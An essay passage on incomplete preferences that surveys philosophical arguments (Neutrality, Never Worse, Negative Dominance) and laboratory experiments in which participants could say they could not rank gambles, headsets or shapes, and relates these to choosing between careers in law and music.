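Doody reports that Hare favors taking the $20 because any reason Ana could give for choosing the regular box applies equally to the larger one. Both give her an even chance of each holiday, and the larger box also gives her $20. Hare calls the underlying view Prospectism. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* describes applying it by listing every complete ranking that keeps Ana's existing preferences and calculating expected utilities for each. The larger box has the higher expected utility on every ranking, because the holidays contribute equally to both boxes and only the larger one adds $20. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz takes the same side and, Doody reports, defends a principle very similar to Neutrality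 under the name Permutation.

Schoenfield defends the other side with a case about charity. You want to give money either to a meals programme for homeless people or to an arts programme in a poor school, and the two gifts would be on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. You then notice a traveller with a heavy suitcase walking east, and you could give him a lift. Every utility function in the set that represents these values favours driving east. Schoenfield thinks you may still drive west, because you know that going east won't have a better result than going west.

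Expected value is only a guide to getting things that are actually valuable. Schoenfield compares a rule that requires you to drive east to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when you know that neither is healthier. On this view, which outcome goes with which side of the coin matters because it determines what Ana can know about how her options really compare. Neutrality leaves out that information, so a defender of Never Worse has a principled reason to reject Neutrality.

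*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) replies to two arguments for a principle very close to Never Worse. One is that Ana may adopt the attitude she knows she would have if she were fully informed. But suppose a coin toss has put a better prize in one of two boxes and a worse one in the other. Ana knows she wouldn't be indifferent between the boxes if she were fully informed, but she should be indifferent now. Rabinowicz made this point too. Anyone who uses the argument needs to explain why Ana may lack a preference now because she expects to lack one once informed, when she may not lack indifference now for the same reason.

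The other argument is Schoenfield's, that only final outcomes matter. One way to apply it is to ignore the cases where Ana has no preference between the outcomes, and decide by the rest. Francis and Gustafsson show that this can send her round in circles. In this adaptation of their example, three events are equally likely and a small bonus doesn't give Ana a preference between law and music:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
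|---|---|---|---|
| A | Law + bonus | Music | Law |
| B | Law | Law + bonus | Music |
| C | Music | Law | Law + bonus |

She has a preference between the outcomes of A and B only in event 1, where she prefers A's. Between B and C, she has one only in event 2, where she prefers B's, and between C and A only in event 3, where she prefers C's. So she would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

One proposal is to compare gambles by the considerations that make their outcomes attractive. For example, suppose a lawyer earns more and a poet has more fulfilling work. One gamble makes you a lawyer if a fair coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other swaps the careers and adds a dollar to your salary either way. Both offer the same chance of fulfilling work, but the second pays a dollar more on average. Everything you care about is either balanced between the gambles or favours the second,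 although you still can't rank the careers.

Defenders of Never Worse could say that this just assumes Neutrality for each consideration separately. Francis and Gustafsson therefore give another argument, which applies Neutrality only where comparisons are easy. Suppose there is a dead-end job that is worse than both law and music in every way Ana cares about, and again three events are equally likely:

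| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Law | Music | Dead end |
| E | Dead end | Music | Law |
| F | Music | Dead end | Law |
| G | Music | Law | Dead end |

Moving from D to E swaps law and the dead-end job between two equally likely events. Ana can easily compare these outcomes, so she has no reason to care which event brings which and should be indifferent between D and E. The same reasoning applies to moving from E to F, which swaps music and the dead-end job, and from F to G, which swaps law and the dead-end job again. So if her preferences are transitive, she should be indifferent between D and G.

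D and G both bring the dead-end job in event 3. By the Sure-Thing Principle, outcomes that two gambles share shouldn't affect the choice between them, so we can ignore that event. In the other two events, one gamble brings law in event 1 and music in event 2, and the other brings the reverse. Ana should therefore be indifferent between the gambles even though she can't rank law and music. If we add a dollar to both of these outcomes in one gamble, she should prefer that gamble.

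This seems to be the strongest argument in the debate. To resist it, a defender of Never Worse must reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the idea that it doesn't matter which side of a fair coin wins the better of two easily compared prizes. Doody thinks defenders of principles like Never Worse should reject transitivity, despite the risk of making trades that leave a person worse off.

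### Doody's second result

Accepting Neutrality also has a drawback, as Doody shows with a second impossibility result that replaces Never Worse with a principle harder to deny. Under this principle, if one option is never worse than another and is more than 50 per cent likely to be better, rationality doesn't require Ana to prefer the other.

Suppose we offer her the larger box, with its $20, for a fee of $2.50, or let her roll a die instead. If the die lands on 2 to 6, she gets the larger box free, and if it lands on 1, she gets the regular box with nothing added. The die has a five in six chance of saving her the fee. If it lands on 1, she gets one holiday instead of the other with $17.50, and she has no preference between those. So it seems that she may let the die decide.

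But we can also argue that she must pay if she is risk-neutral and values money the same way whichever holiday she gets.

1. Paying leaves her with an even chance of each holiday and $17.50. This is better than the regular box with $17, which gives the same chances of each holiday and 50 cents less.
2. The regular box with $17 is better than the regular box with a five in six chance of $20.25, because that chance is worth only $16.88.
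3. The regular box with a five in six chance of $20.25 is better than letting the die decide, which gives the same chances of each holiday and only a five in six chance of $20.

By transitivity, Ana should prefer paying to letting the die decide. Doody's proof uses a principle that compares only outcomes of the same event, and applies it only where she can compare them, so it doesn't rely on Neutrality.

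Prospectism implies that Ana must pay, and Doody thinks its followers should explain why the opposite seems right. Doody resists giving up on a decision theory for such cases and telling Ana to make up her mind about the holidays first, doubting that people could resolve all their ambivalence or that ambivalence is always a flaw.

### Lederman's puzzle about mixed prizes

Lederman proposes a different restriction, Negative Dominance. If Ana prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer at least one possible prize of the first to at least one possible prize of the second. She may still prefer the larger box, because it might contain the skiing holiday with $20, which is better than the skiing holiday alone, a possible prize in the regular box. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is compatible with always preferring a gamble that offers the same chances of better prizes.

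Principles for judging gambles can conflict. Suppose Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, is neutral about risk, and values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she owns and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. We offer her a coin toss between the two trades. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would like. But she will end up making one of the trades, and she doesn't prefer either to what she has.

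Lederman finds it bizarre that she should want the coin toss. Yet we can derive that preference from standard assumptions:

1. Mira is indifferent to a coin toss for four matchsticks, and to a coin toss for four marbles.
2. She should therefore be indifferent to rolling a four-sided die that combines them, with one face each for winning four matchsticks, losing four matchsticks, winning four marbles and losing four marbles.
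3. We improve the die. When she loses four matchsticks she now also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles she also gains four matchsticks. She should now want to play.
4. On two faces of the improved die she gains four matchsticks and loses either four marbles or none, which is an average loss of two. On the other two she gains four marbles and loses an average of two matchsticks. She should value this exactly as she values the coin toss between the two trades.

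Steps 2 and 4 use the Independence axiom, which lets us replace part of a gamble with something Mira values equally. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and develops a theory without Independence.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. Suppose one job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 with 30 days. You might reasonably prefer the first job because it is better on average in both respects, even if you wouldn't prefer it to either of the second job's possible packages. This example is more persuasive than the one with marbles, perhaps because we are used to judging uncertain jobs by their average pay. But the two cases have the same structure, so it is hard to accept one verdict and reject the other.

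Another response is to reject incompleteness. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) combine Negative Dominance with the principle that a gamble is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, the two rule out many kinds of incompleteness in moral value and in what is good for a person. If Ana believes that the values she is trying to track are incomplete, she may therefore have to reject one of these principles or assumptions. The argument doesn't show that her own ranking is complete.

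### Two uncertain careers that are hard to compare

Risk can settle a choice between careers even when Ana can't compare the careers themselves. Take the earlier example in which one of her utility functions favours law by 60 to 50 and the other favours music by 50 to 40. Suppose these are now the values of success, and failure is worth 0. If she has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in law, then law school is worth 36 on one function and 24 on the other. A conservatoire is worth 50 times her chance of succeeding in music:

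| Chance of success in music | What both functions support |
|---|---|
| Below 48% | Law school |
| 48% to 72% | No preference |
| Above 72% | The conservatoire |

If her chance of succeeding in music is 20 per cent, she should say "lawyer" without hesitation. Defenders of Never Worse can agree, since she might succeed at law school where she would fail in music. She doesn't prefer being a lawyer to being a musician, though an interviewer who hears her quick answer might think she does.

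Uncertainty also makes the gap in her preferences look smaller. The gap was 20 units wide when both careers were certain to succeed, but it is only 12 units wide if each has a 60 per cent chance of success. A guaranteed bonus of just over 6 units for either career is then enough to make her choose it. A researcher who offered bonuses for choosing law school or the conservatoire would underestimate how hard Ana finds it to compare the lives they lead to.

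The gap can disappear if both options could lead to either career. Suppose two universities each admit Ana without telling her whether she will study law or music, with an even chance of each, and one of them offers a €1,000 scholarship. If she accepts Hare's reasoning, she will take the scholarship, just as she would if she were indifferent between law and music. If she accepts Schoenfield's, she may turn it down, which someone with a complete ranking of the outcomes would have no good reason to do. So refusing the scholarship would be some evidence that her preferences are incomplete, but accepting it wouldn't show that she can rank the two careers.

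## Experiments that let people decline to choose

The simplest way to find out whether Ana can rank two options is to let her say that she can't. Economists have tried this in the laboratory with small gambles, headphones and gift cards. They usually pay people according to their choices, so that everyone has a reason to answer carefully. For example, a person who picks gamble A over gamble B plays gamble A for real money. But someone who says "I can't rank these" hasn't picked anything, and the experimenter still has to pay her somehow. The payment rule can then influence who gives that answer:

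| What happens after "I can't rank these" | How this can distort the answers |
|---|---|
| A coin toss decides | People who are indifferent lose nothing by saying it, and people who like to randomise gain |
| The experimenter decides | People who trust the experimenter's judgement have a reason to say it |
| She gets nothing | People who can't rank the options guess |
| She chooses later | People who want more time or information say it |
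| The question doesn't affect her pay | People who want to finish quickly lose little by saying it |

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) dates the earliest experiments with an "I do not know" option to the 1980s. The experimenter chose for anyone who used it, and about 10 per cent of people showed indecision. In a 2015 experiment by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, people compared a gamble with a rising series of sure payments. They could mark the comparisons they were unsure about, but also had to name the one payment at which they would switch. Here 87 per cent said they were unsure at least once. Only the switching payment affected earnings, so people lost no money by admitting doubt, though the tasks also differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

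### Paying people for a question they never see

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to give people a reason to report their doubts honestly. They recruited 639 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. The gambles' payouts depended on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it wasn't a verb and $2 if it was, and another paid $9 or $11. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble first, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

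Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that they would use each person's answers to estimate which gambles she liked, then give her the gamble she seemed likely to prefer in a question she would never see. Participants didn't simply receive the gambles they ranked first. The researchers ignored every comparison a participant marked "don't know", so guessing could spoil the estimate, and skipping comparisons she could make would leave it less accurate.

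In one version, they estimated how much each person disliked risk and used this to predict her choice between two gambles that she hadn't compared with each other. The first paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and $2 if it was, and the second paid $9 and $5 respectively. If she thinks there is a one in three chance of a verb, the first gamble pays $10 on average and the second $7.67, so she should take the first if she is neutral about risk. But if her utility is the logarithm of her winnings, the gambles are worth sure payments of about $7.32 and $7.40 to her, so she should take the second. A few careless answers could change the estimate of her risk aversion enough to reverse the prediction.

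Most participants faced a different version, which assumed nothing about the form of their utility. When a participant ranked one gamble above another, Nielsen and Rigotti added an improved copy of the higher-ranked gamble to a list of gambles they might pay her. This version also has a weakness, because someone who imagined that the list already contained excellent gambles would not want to replace them. Answers followed about the same pattern in both versions.

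Of the 639 participants, 39 per cent said "I don't know" at least once. Those participants said it in an average of 3.3 out of 50 comparisons, and nobody said it more than 17 times. About 3 per cent of all answers were "I don't know".

People seemed to distinguish "I don't know" from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. People also tended to report ties between similar gambles and to say "I don't know" when the gambles were far apart and they had to weigh a large gain in one case against a large loss in the other. This fits the idea that big trade-offs are harder to judge than small ones.

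But "I don't know how I rank these" could also mean that someone has a ranking and hasn't worked it out. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 people comparisons with some payments hidden behind symbols or written as long formulas. About half said "I don't know" when they saw the formulas, and 76 per cent did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people use the answer when they should. It also shows that people use it when they lack facts or haven't done the arithmetic, so we can't assume that the 39 per cent would still have had gaps in their preferences after thinking longer.

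Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that this payment scheme doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is in participants' interest. They also point out that people who would most like a random mix of two gambles have no way to say so. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that some beliefs could give a participant a reason to answer dishonestly, and rely on evidence that people answered honestly in practice. Reassuringly, 91 per cent of those who never said "I don't know" explained that they always preferred one gamble. But when Nielsen and Rigotti showed everyone the details of the estimation, the share who ever said "I don't know" was 31 per cent instead of 41, although this difference could be due to chance.

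### Whether the doubt came from beliefs or tastes

A participant might be unable to rank two gambles because she can't settle on a probability that the word will be a verb, or because she can't say how much risk she is willing to take. Nielsen and Rigotti call the first imprecise beliefs and the second imprecise tastes. We can represent them with a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions, as we did for Ana.

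The researchers asked everyone to estimate the chance of a verb and to say whether they were certain of their estimate. The 47 per cent who weren't certain could give a range, and their ranges were 19 percentage points wide on average. Of these people, 43 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain. The difference should have been much larger if imprecise beliefs caused most of the gaps. People with wider ranges were also no more likely to say "I don't know" than people with narrow ones.

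Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people, telling some that the probability was one third and others that it was one half. The share who said "I don't know" at least once was 37 per cent, almost the same as before. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps came mainly from tastes.

The second experiment is good evidence that imprecise beliefs weren't the main cause. It is weaker evidence that tastes were, because participants may have found the calculation too hard. Even with a known probability, a participant has to combine two payments with two chances for each gamble and then compare the results. If she gives up halfway, her problem is computational uncertainty, and she might still have a definite attitude to risk. To rule this out, we could show people the average payment and the spread of each gamble, or give them more time, and see whether they still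 said "I don't know".

### What happened when people had to choose

The same 639 people also made all 50 comparisons without the options to call a tie or say "I don't know". The order of the two parts was random. In the part without those options, the experimenters paid people according to the gamble they picked.

People contradicted themselves more often when they had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti looked for violations of transitivity, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. They found violations in 4.0 per cent of the cases they could check when choice was forced. When people could decline, the rate was 1.7 per cent, counting only definite rankings. It rises to 3.3 per cent if we also count contradictions that involve reported ties, which makes the difference fairly small.

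Gaps and ties explain only some of the extra contradictions. Of the violations in forced choice, 29 per cent involved a comparison that the person had elsewhere called a tie or declined to make, compared with 22 per cent of the cases without a violation.

Nielsen and Rigotti also suggest that people have gaps in their preferences that they don't report. Participants who ranked one gamble above another when they could decline picked the other gamble 14 per cent of the time when forced to choose. If we treat each reversal as a sign of incomplete preferences, 95 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. Adding those who said "I don't know" but never reversed a ranking brings the total to 98 per cent.

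This figure is much weaker evidence than the 39 per cent, because a single slip is enough to count someone as having incomplete preferences. A typical participant gave a definite ranking in about 45 comparisons. If she had complete preferences but slipped in one comparison in fifteen, her chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − (14/15)⁴⁵, or about 96 per cent. Slips this common are quite plausible. When one gamble paid more than the other whether or not the word was a verb, 11 per cent of answers failed to rank it first, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a gap in her preferences there.

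In support of their interpretation, Nielsen and Rigotti note that comparisons with more reversals also drew more "I don't know" answers (correlations of 0.80 and 0.83). But the model of repeated estimates predicts this too. If two gambles are worth nearly the same to someone with a complete ranking, she will often reverse her answer and often feel unsure of it. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate incomplete preferences from choices that vary at random.

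### Paying to put off a choice

We can see whether people will pay to avoid choosing, instead of asking them whether they can rank two options. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) did this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, using five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. For example, the wireless one came from a little-known brand. People at the University of St Andrews saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, as is standard in such experiments. The other group could also say "I'm not choosing now".

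At the end, the experimenters picked one menu at random for each person and asked for a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset she had chosen. A winner who had put off choosing from that menu lost £1 of her starting money in the first experiment and 50p in the second. A winner who had chosen earlier but changed her mind lost £4 or £6. Deferring therefore made sense for someone who thought she might regret an immediate choice.

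About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred at nearly half of the menus. Of everyone who could defer, 71 per cent made choices that never contradicted each other, compared with 57 per cent of those who couldn't. The comparison covers 282 people from two experiments, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in either experiment alone.

People who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same menus and subtracting the share of them who happened to be consistent. After this correction, the figures are 61 per cent for people who could defer and 57 per cent for those who couldn't, so most of the gap disappears.

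Results from a personality questionnaire give better support to the idea that forced choice makes hesitant people inconsistent. Among the most indecisive third, 47 per cent of those who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78 per cent of those who could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent.

It is less clear that people deferred because their preferences were incomplete. In the first experiment, they could try on the headsets before the final choice, so they may have been paying for information. But people deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new. They may have wanted more time to think. Someone who knows that no amount of thought will give her a ranking has no reason to pay 50p to choose from the same menu later, unless she dislikes choosing.

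Some evidence suggests that thinking helped. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu. Leaving out everyone's first five choices shrinks the gap between the two groups from 14 percentage points to 8. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning their preferences by introspection. If so, some of the early hesitation arose because people hadn't finished working out what they preferred.

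Some people also seem to have deferred for reasons unrelated to comparing headsets. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred when the menu had only one headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis but report that their main results hold with these people included.

In an earlier experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, people could commit to a gamble or a sum of cash, or keep both options open for a week. Some kept both open even though committing would have earned them slightly better prizes. As with the headsets, this could reflect a gap in their preferences or uncertainty about what they would want a week later.

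### Choosing several things at once

Both of these experiments on postponing gave people no good way to show indifference. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let people select as many items from a menu as they liked. The items were pairs of £10 gift cards, and the analysis covers 273 people who each saw 50 menus. Some had to select at least one item every time, while others could pay a little to postpone the choice.

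Someone who selects two items may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Her other selections can tell us which is more likely. Suppose she selects both A and B from a menu of just those two, and selects only C from a menu of A and C. If she is indifferent between A and B, she should also select only C from a menu of B and C, because she prefers C to A and considers A exactly as good as B. If she selects both B and C, she probably can't rank B against A or C. Item C serves the same purpose as a sweetening, but nobody has to add money to an option.

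Letting people postpone may show more directly whether they find two options equally good or can't rank them. One of Gerasimou's models describes someone who selects every item that is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpones if there is no such item. Given two items, she selects both if they are equally good and postpones if she can't rank them.

Gerasimou tested three models and counted a model as explaining a person well if her selections were within 10 per cent of a perfect fit. A complete ranking best explained 34 per cent of people, and one of two models with incomplete preferences best explained 22 per cent. About two thirds of the second group showed indifference between some items and indecision between others. This is evidence that people can have both, and that we can tell them apart without asking people to describe their state of mind.

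Nearly 80 per cent of the people whose choices one of the models explained well were indifferent between at least two items. This is surprising if, as Mandler argues, exact indifference is rare, but ties may have been unusually common here because the cards all had the same face value. Some people may also have selected everything that was good enough, or selected several items because they liked leaving the result to chance. Gerasimou estimates that a further 10 per cent consistently did one or the other. The choices of about a third of people remain unexplained.

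### Leaving the choice to chance

Any experiment that settles undecided cases with a coin toss has a problem if people like randomising. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and Ana can win a prize by betting on either colour. If she bets on red, her chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If she tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on, her chance is exactly 50 per cent whatever is in the urn. She might therefore want the coin toss because she would know her chance of winning, even if she has complete preferences.

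Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tried to separate this motive from incomplete preferences in a 2019 study, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe. People repeatedly chose between a bet with unknown odds and a lottery with known odds, or let a random device decide. Half of them used the device more than once.

Indifference can't easily explain this. Suppose Ana uses the device whether the lottery offers a 40, 45 or 50 per cent chance of winning. If she were indifferent between the bet and the 40 per cent lottery, she would prefer the 45 per cent lottery to the bet. So she can be indifferent in at most one of the three cases.

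In a second experiment, Cettolin and Riedl asked whether people would pay a small amount to use the randomising device. Of those who used it more than once, about a third were always willing to pay, so they probably liked randomising. Half were never willing to pay. Cettolin and Riedl conclude that this half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences caused by imprecise beliefs, and used the device because they couldn't rank the options, not because they liked randomising.

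This conclusion depends on how we interpret a refusal to pay. Someone who likes randomising only a little could also refuse, if the fee was more than it was worth to her. Halevy and colleagues add that some general theories in which people have complete preferences but avoid unknown odds can also explain repeated use of the device.

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found that between half and three quarters of people randomise across a range of choices between a gamble and other options, even when they know all the odds. They noted that this might suggest incomplete preferences, but that some theories that assume complete preferences also predict it. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* describes an experiment designed to separate three explanations for why people mix gambles. Random variation in choices explained most of the mixing, and incomplete preferences explained only a small share. We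 therefore shouldn't assume that everyone who accepts a coin toss is unable to rank the options.

### Comparing the areas of shapes

Halevy and colleagues wanted a test that would work even if people like to randomise. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto looked at two shapes and bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. There was only one prize and everybody wanted to win it, so if a student couldn't rank the two bets, the reason had to be her beliefs about the shapes and not her tastes.

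Students could bet on the left shape, the right shape or a random mix of the two. They also compared each bet with lotteries that had known chances of winning. A student could name a single chance of winning, such as 60 per cent, above which she preferred the lottery and below which she preferred the bet. Or she could give a range, and a coin toss would choose between the bet and any lottery whose chance of winning fell within that range.

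Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. Halevy and colleagues prove that complete preferences can't explain this, even if she likes to hedge her bets. We can see why by considering a lottery with a 55 per cent chance of winning:

1. She accepts a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery when she could have had the lottery for certain. If her preferences are complete, she must find the coin toss at least as good as the lottery.
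2. The same is true of a coin toss between the right bet and the lottery.
3. If she likes to hedge, a random mix of these two coin tosses must also be at least as good as the lottery.
4. The mix gives her the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets will win, so her total chance of winning is 0.5 × 55 + 25 = 52.5 per cent.

She would then have to regard a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize as at least as good as a 55 per cent chance. Someone who disliked hedging could reject step 3, but would have little reason to accept the coin tosses.

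In 53 per cent of rounds, students answered as standard expected utility theory predicts. They gave at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds, and in 43 per cent of those (about one round in six overall) their answers were incompatible with every theory in which preferences are complete and people like to hedge. Most students (73 per cent) gave such incompatible answers at least once.

Students chose a random mix of the two bets in 63 per cent of rounds. In about a third of these rounds, they seemed to be exactly indifferent between the bets. In 38 per cent, a liking for hedging could explain their answers, and in the remaining 30 per cent, neither explanation worked. Halevy and colleagues regard this last figure as a minimum for how often preferences were incomplete, because someone with incomplete preferences could still happen to give answers that fit a complete ranking.

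The payment rule may still have influenced the ranges. The test assumes that students thought about each lottery separately. If a student thought about them all together, she would see that naming the middle of her range gives her a better chance of winning than giving the whole range. But for a range 27 points wide, the average in the study, giving the whole range lowers her chance by only slightly less than one percentage point. A student could therefore give a wide range because it felt more honest, or because she didn't notice that it lowered her chance of winning.

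In one pair of rounds especially relevant to careers, students compared two squares in one round and two rectangles in the other, with almost the same areas in both. They did about equally well, picking the larger square 58 per cent of the time and the larger rectangle 55 per cent. But half treated the squares as a tie, by giving exactly 50 per cent for both bets, while only 18 per cent did so for the rectangles. For the rectangles, 54 per cent gave a range, compared with 32 per cent for the squares. We can compare squares by looking at one side of each, but one rectangle may be taller and the other wider, so we have to weigh two differences against each other. This seems to have made students less likely to see a tie and more likely to feel that they couldn't compare the shapes.

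However, there is always a fact about which rectangle is larger, and people could find it out with a ruler. So the experiment shows that people can lack a ranking when they can't judge the facts precisely, but it doesn't show that they would still lack one if they knew the facts. Philosophers such as Raz and Chang are interested in that second case. By removing tastes, Halevy and colleagues made incompleteness easier to identify, but they also removed the most likely reason that someone who knew the facts about two careers would still be unable to rank them.

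### Measuring gaps in beliefs and tastes separately

Nielsen and Rigotti found gaps in people's preferences that seemed to come mostly from tastes, while Halevy and colleagues found gaps that could come only from beliefs. A person can have both kinds. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed payment schemes to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are overall, and how incomplete her beliefs and tastes are separately. In 2022, Nielsen and Rigotti knew of no experiment testing how well such schemes for measuring beliefs work with real people, and they used a simpler, unpaid question.

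To see why separate measurements are useful, suppose Ana can win €100 if the market for musicians is good. She puts the chance of this anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent. She also can't decide how much she dislikes risk. On one of her utility functions, each extra euro is worth the same, and on the other, utility is the square root of the money. This table shows which sure payments could be exactly as good as the bet:

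| What is imprecise | Sure payments as good as the bet | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs only (each euro worth the same) | €30 to €50 | €20 |
| Her tastes only (chance of 50 per cent) | €25 to €50 | €25 |
| Both | €9 to €50 | €41 |

If we asked only for the sure payments, we would find a gap of €41 and not know where it came from. We could isolate her tastes by offering a coin toss for the same €100, since she knows the odds of a coin toss. We could isolate her beliefs by asking which lotteries for €100 are as good as the bet, since the prize is then the same on both sides. Her answer would be any lottery with a chance between 30 and 50 per cent, whichever utility function we used. (As with Ana's earlier bets on the market, this works only if €100 is worth the same to her in a good market as in a bad one.)

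The two narrower gaps don't add up to the wide one, so we can't work out one source by measuring the other and subtracting.

### From gambles and headphones to careers

The options in these experiments are much simpler than careers. A gamble on the word of the day has two possible payments, both stated in full, and is over in three days. Participants don't have to consider whether owning a headset will change what they care about, as they might with a career. If people sometimes can't rank options this simple, it would be surprising if everyone could rank careers in law and music.

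But we can't use the 39 per cent to estimate how many people would say "I can't rank them" if an interviewer asked about careers. The share in Nielsen and Rigotti's study almost doubled when they hid payments or wrote them as formulas, and "lawyer or musician?" leaves out nearly everything about the two careers. We should expect many more people to decline, many of them because they lacked facts. On the other hand, most people have thought about their careers for longer than about any gamble in a laboratory, and some would have a firm answer.

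The stakes were also lower than in a choice of career. Only one in ten of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants received a bonus, which averaged about $12. Someone with so little to gain may say "I don't know" when a minute's thought would give her an answer, or may guess to avoid deciding. People would presumably think harder about a real choice of career. This should remove some of the gaps in their preferences that come from not having thought enough, but it would also give them more considerations to weigh.

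The finding most likely to apply to careers is that people have more trouble choosing between options that differ greatly in several ways. Experiments with gambles and with rectangles both found this, although they used different methods and tested different sources of doubt. Law and music differ in far more ways than two rectangles do. In the hard-case experiments too, a small improvement to one option settled the choice between two law firms much more often than the choice between law and art.

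An interviewer could easily add "they are equally good" and "I can't rank them" as answers to the career question. Giving people a reason to use these answers carefully is harder, because nobody can give Ana a legal career at the end of the survey. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a study by Judd Kessler and colleagues that suggests a way round this. Kessler and colleagues asked employers to rate invented CVs, then used the ratings to match the employers with real students about to graduate from the University of Pennsylvania.

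A university careers service could reverse this design by asking students to rank invented jobs, letting them skip any comparison they couldn't make, and using the remaining answers to find them real summer placements. Ana would then have a reason to make the comparisons she could and skip the others, because a guess might send her to the wrong firm. The service wouldn't know why she had skipped a comparison, but it could ask her again after she had done placements in both fields. If she skipped it again, a lack of facts would be a less likely explanation.
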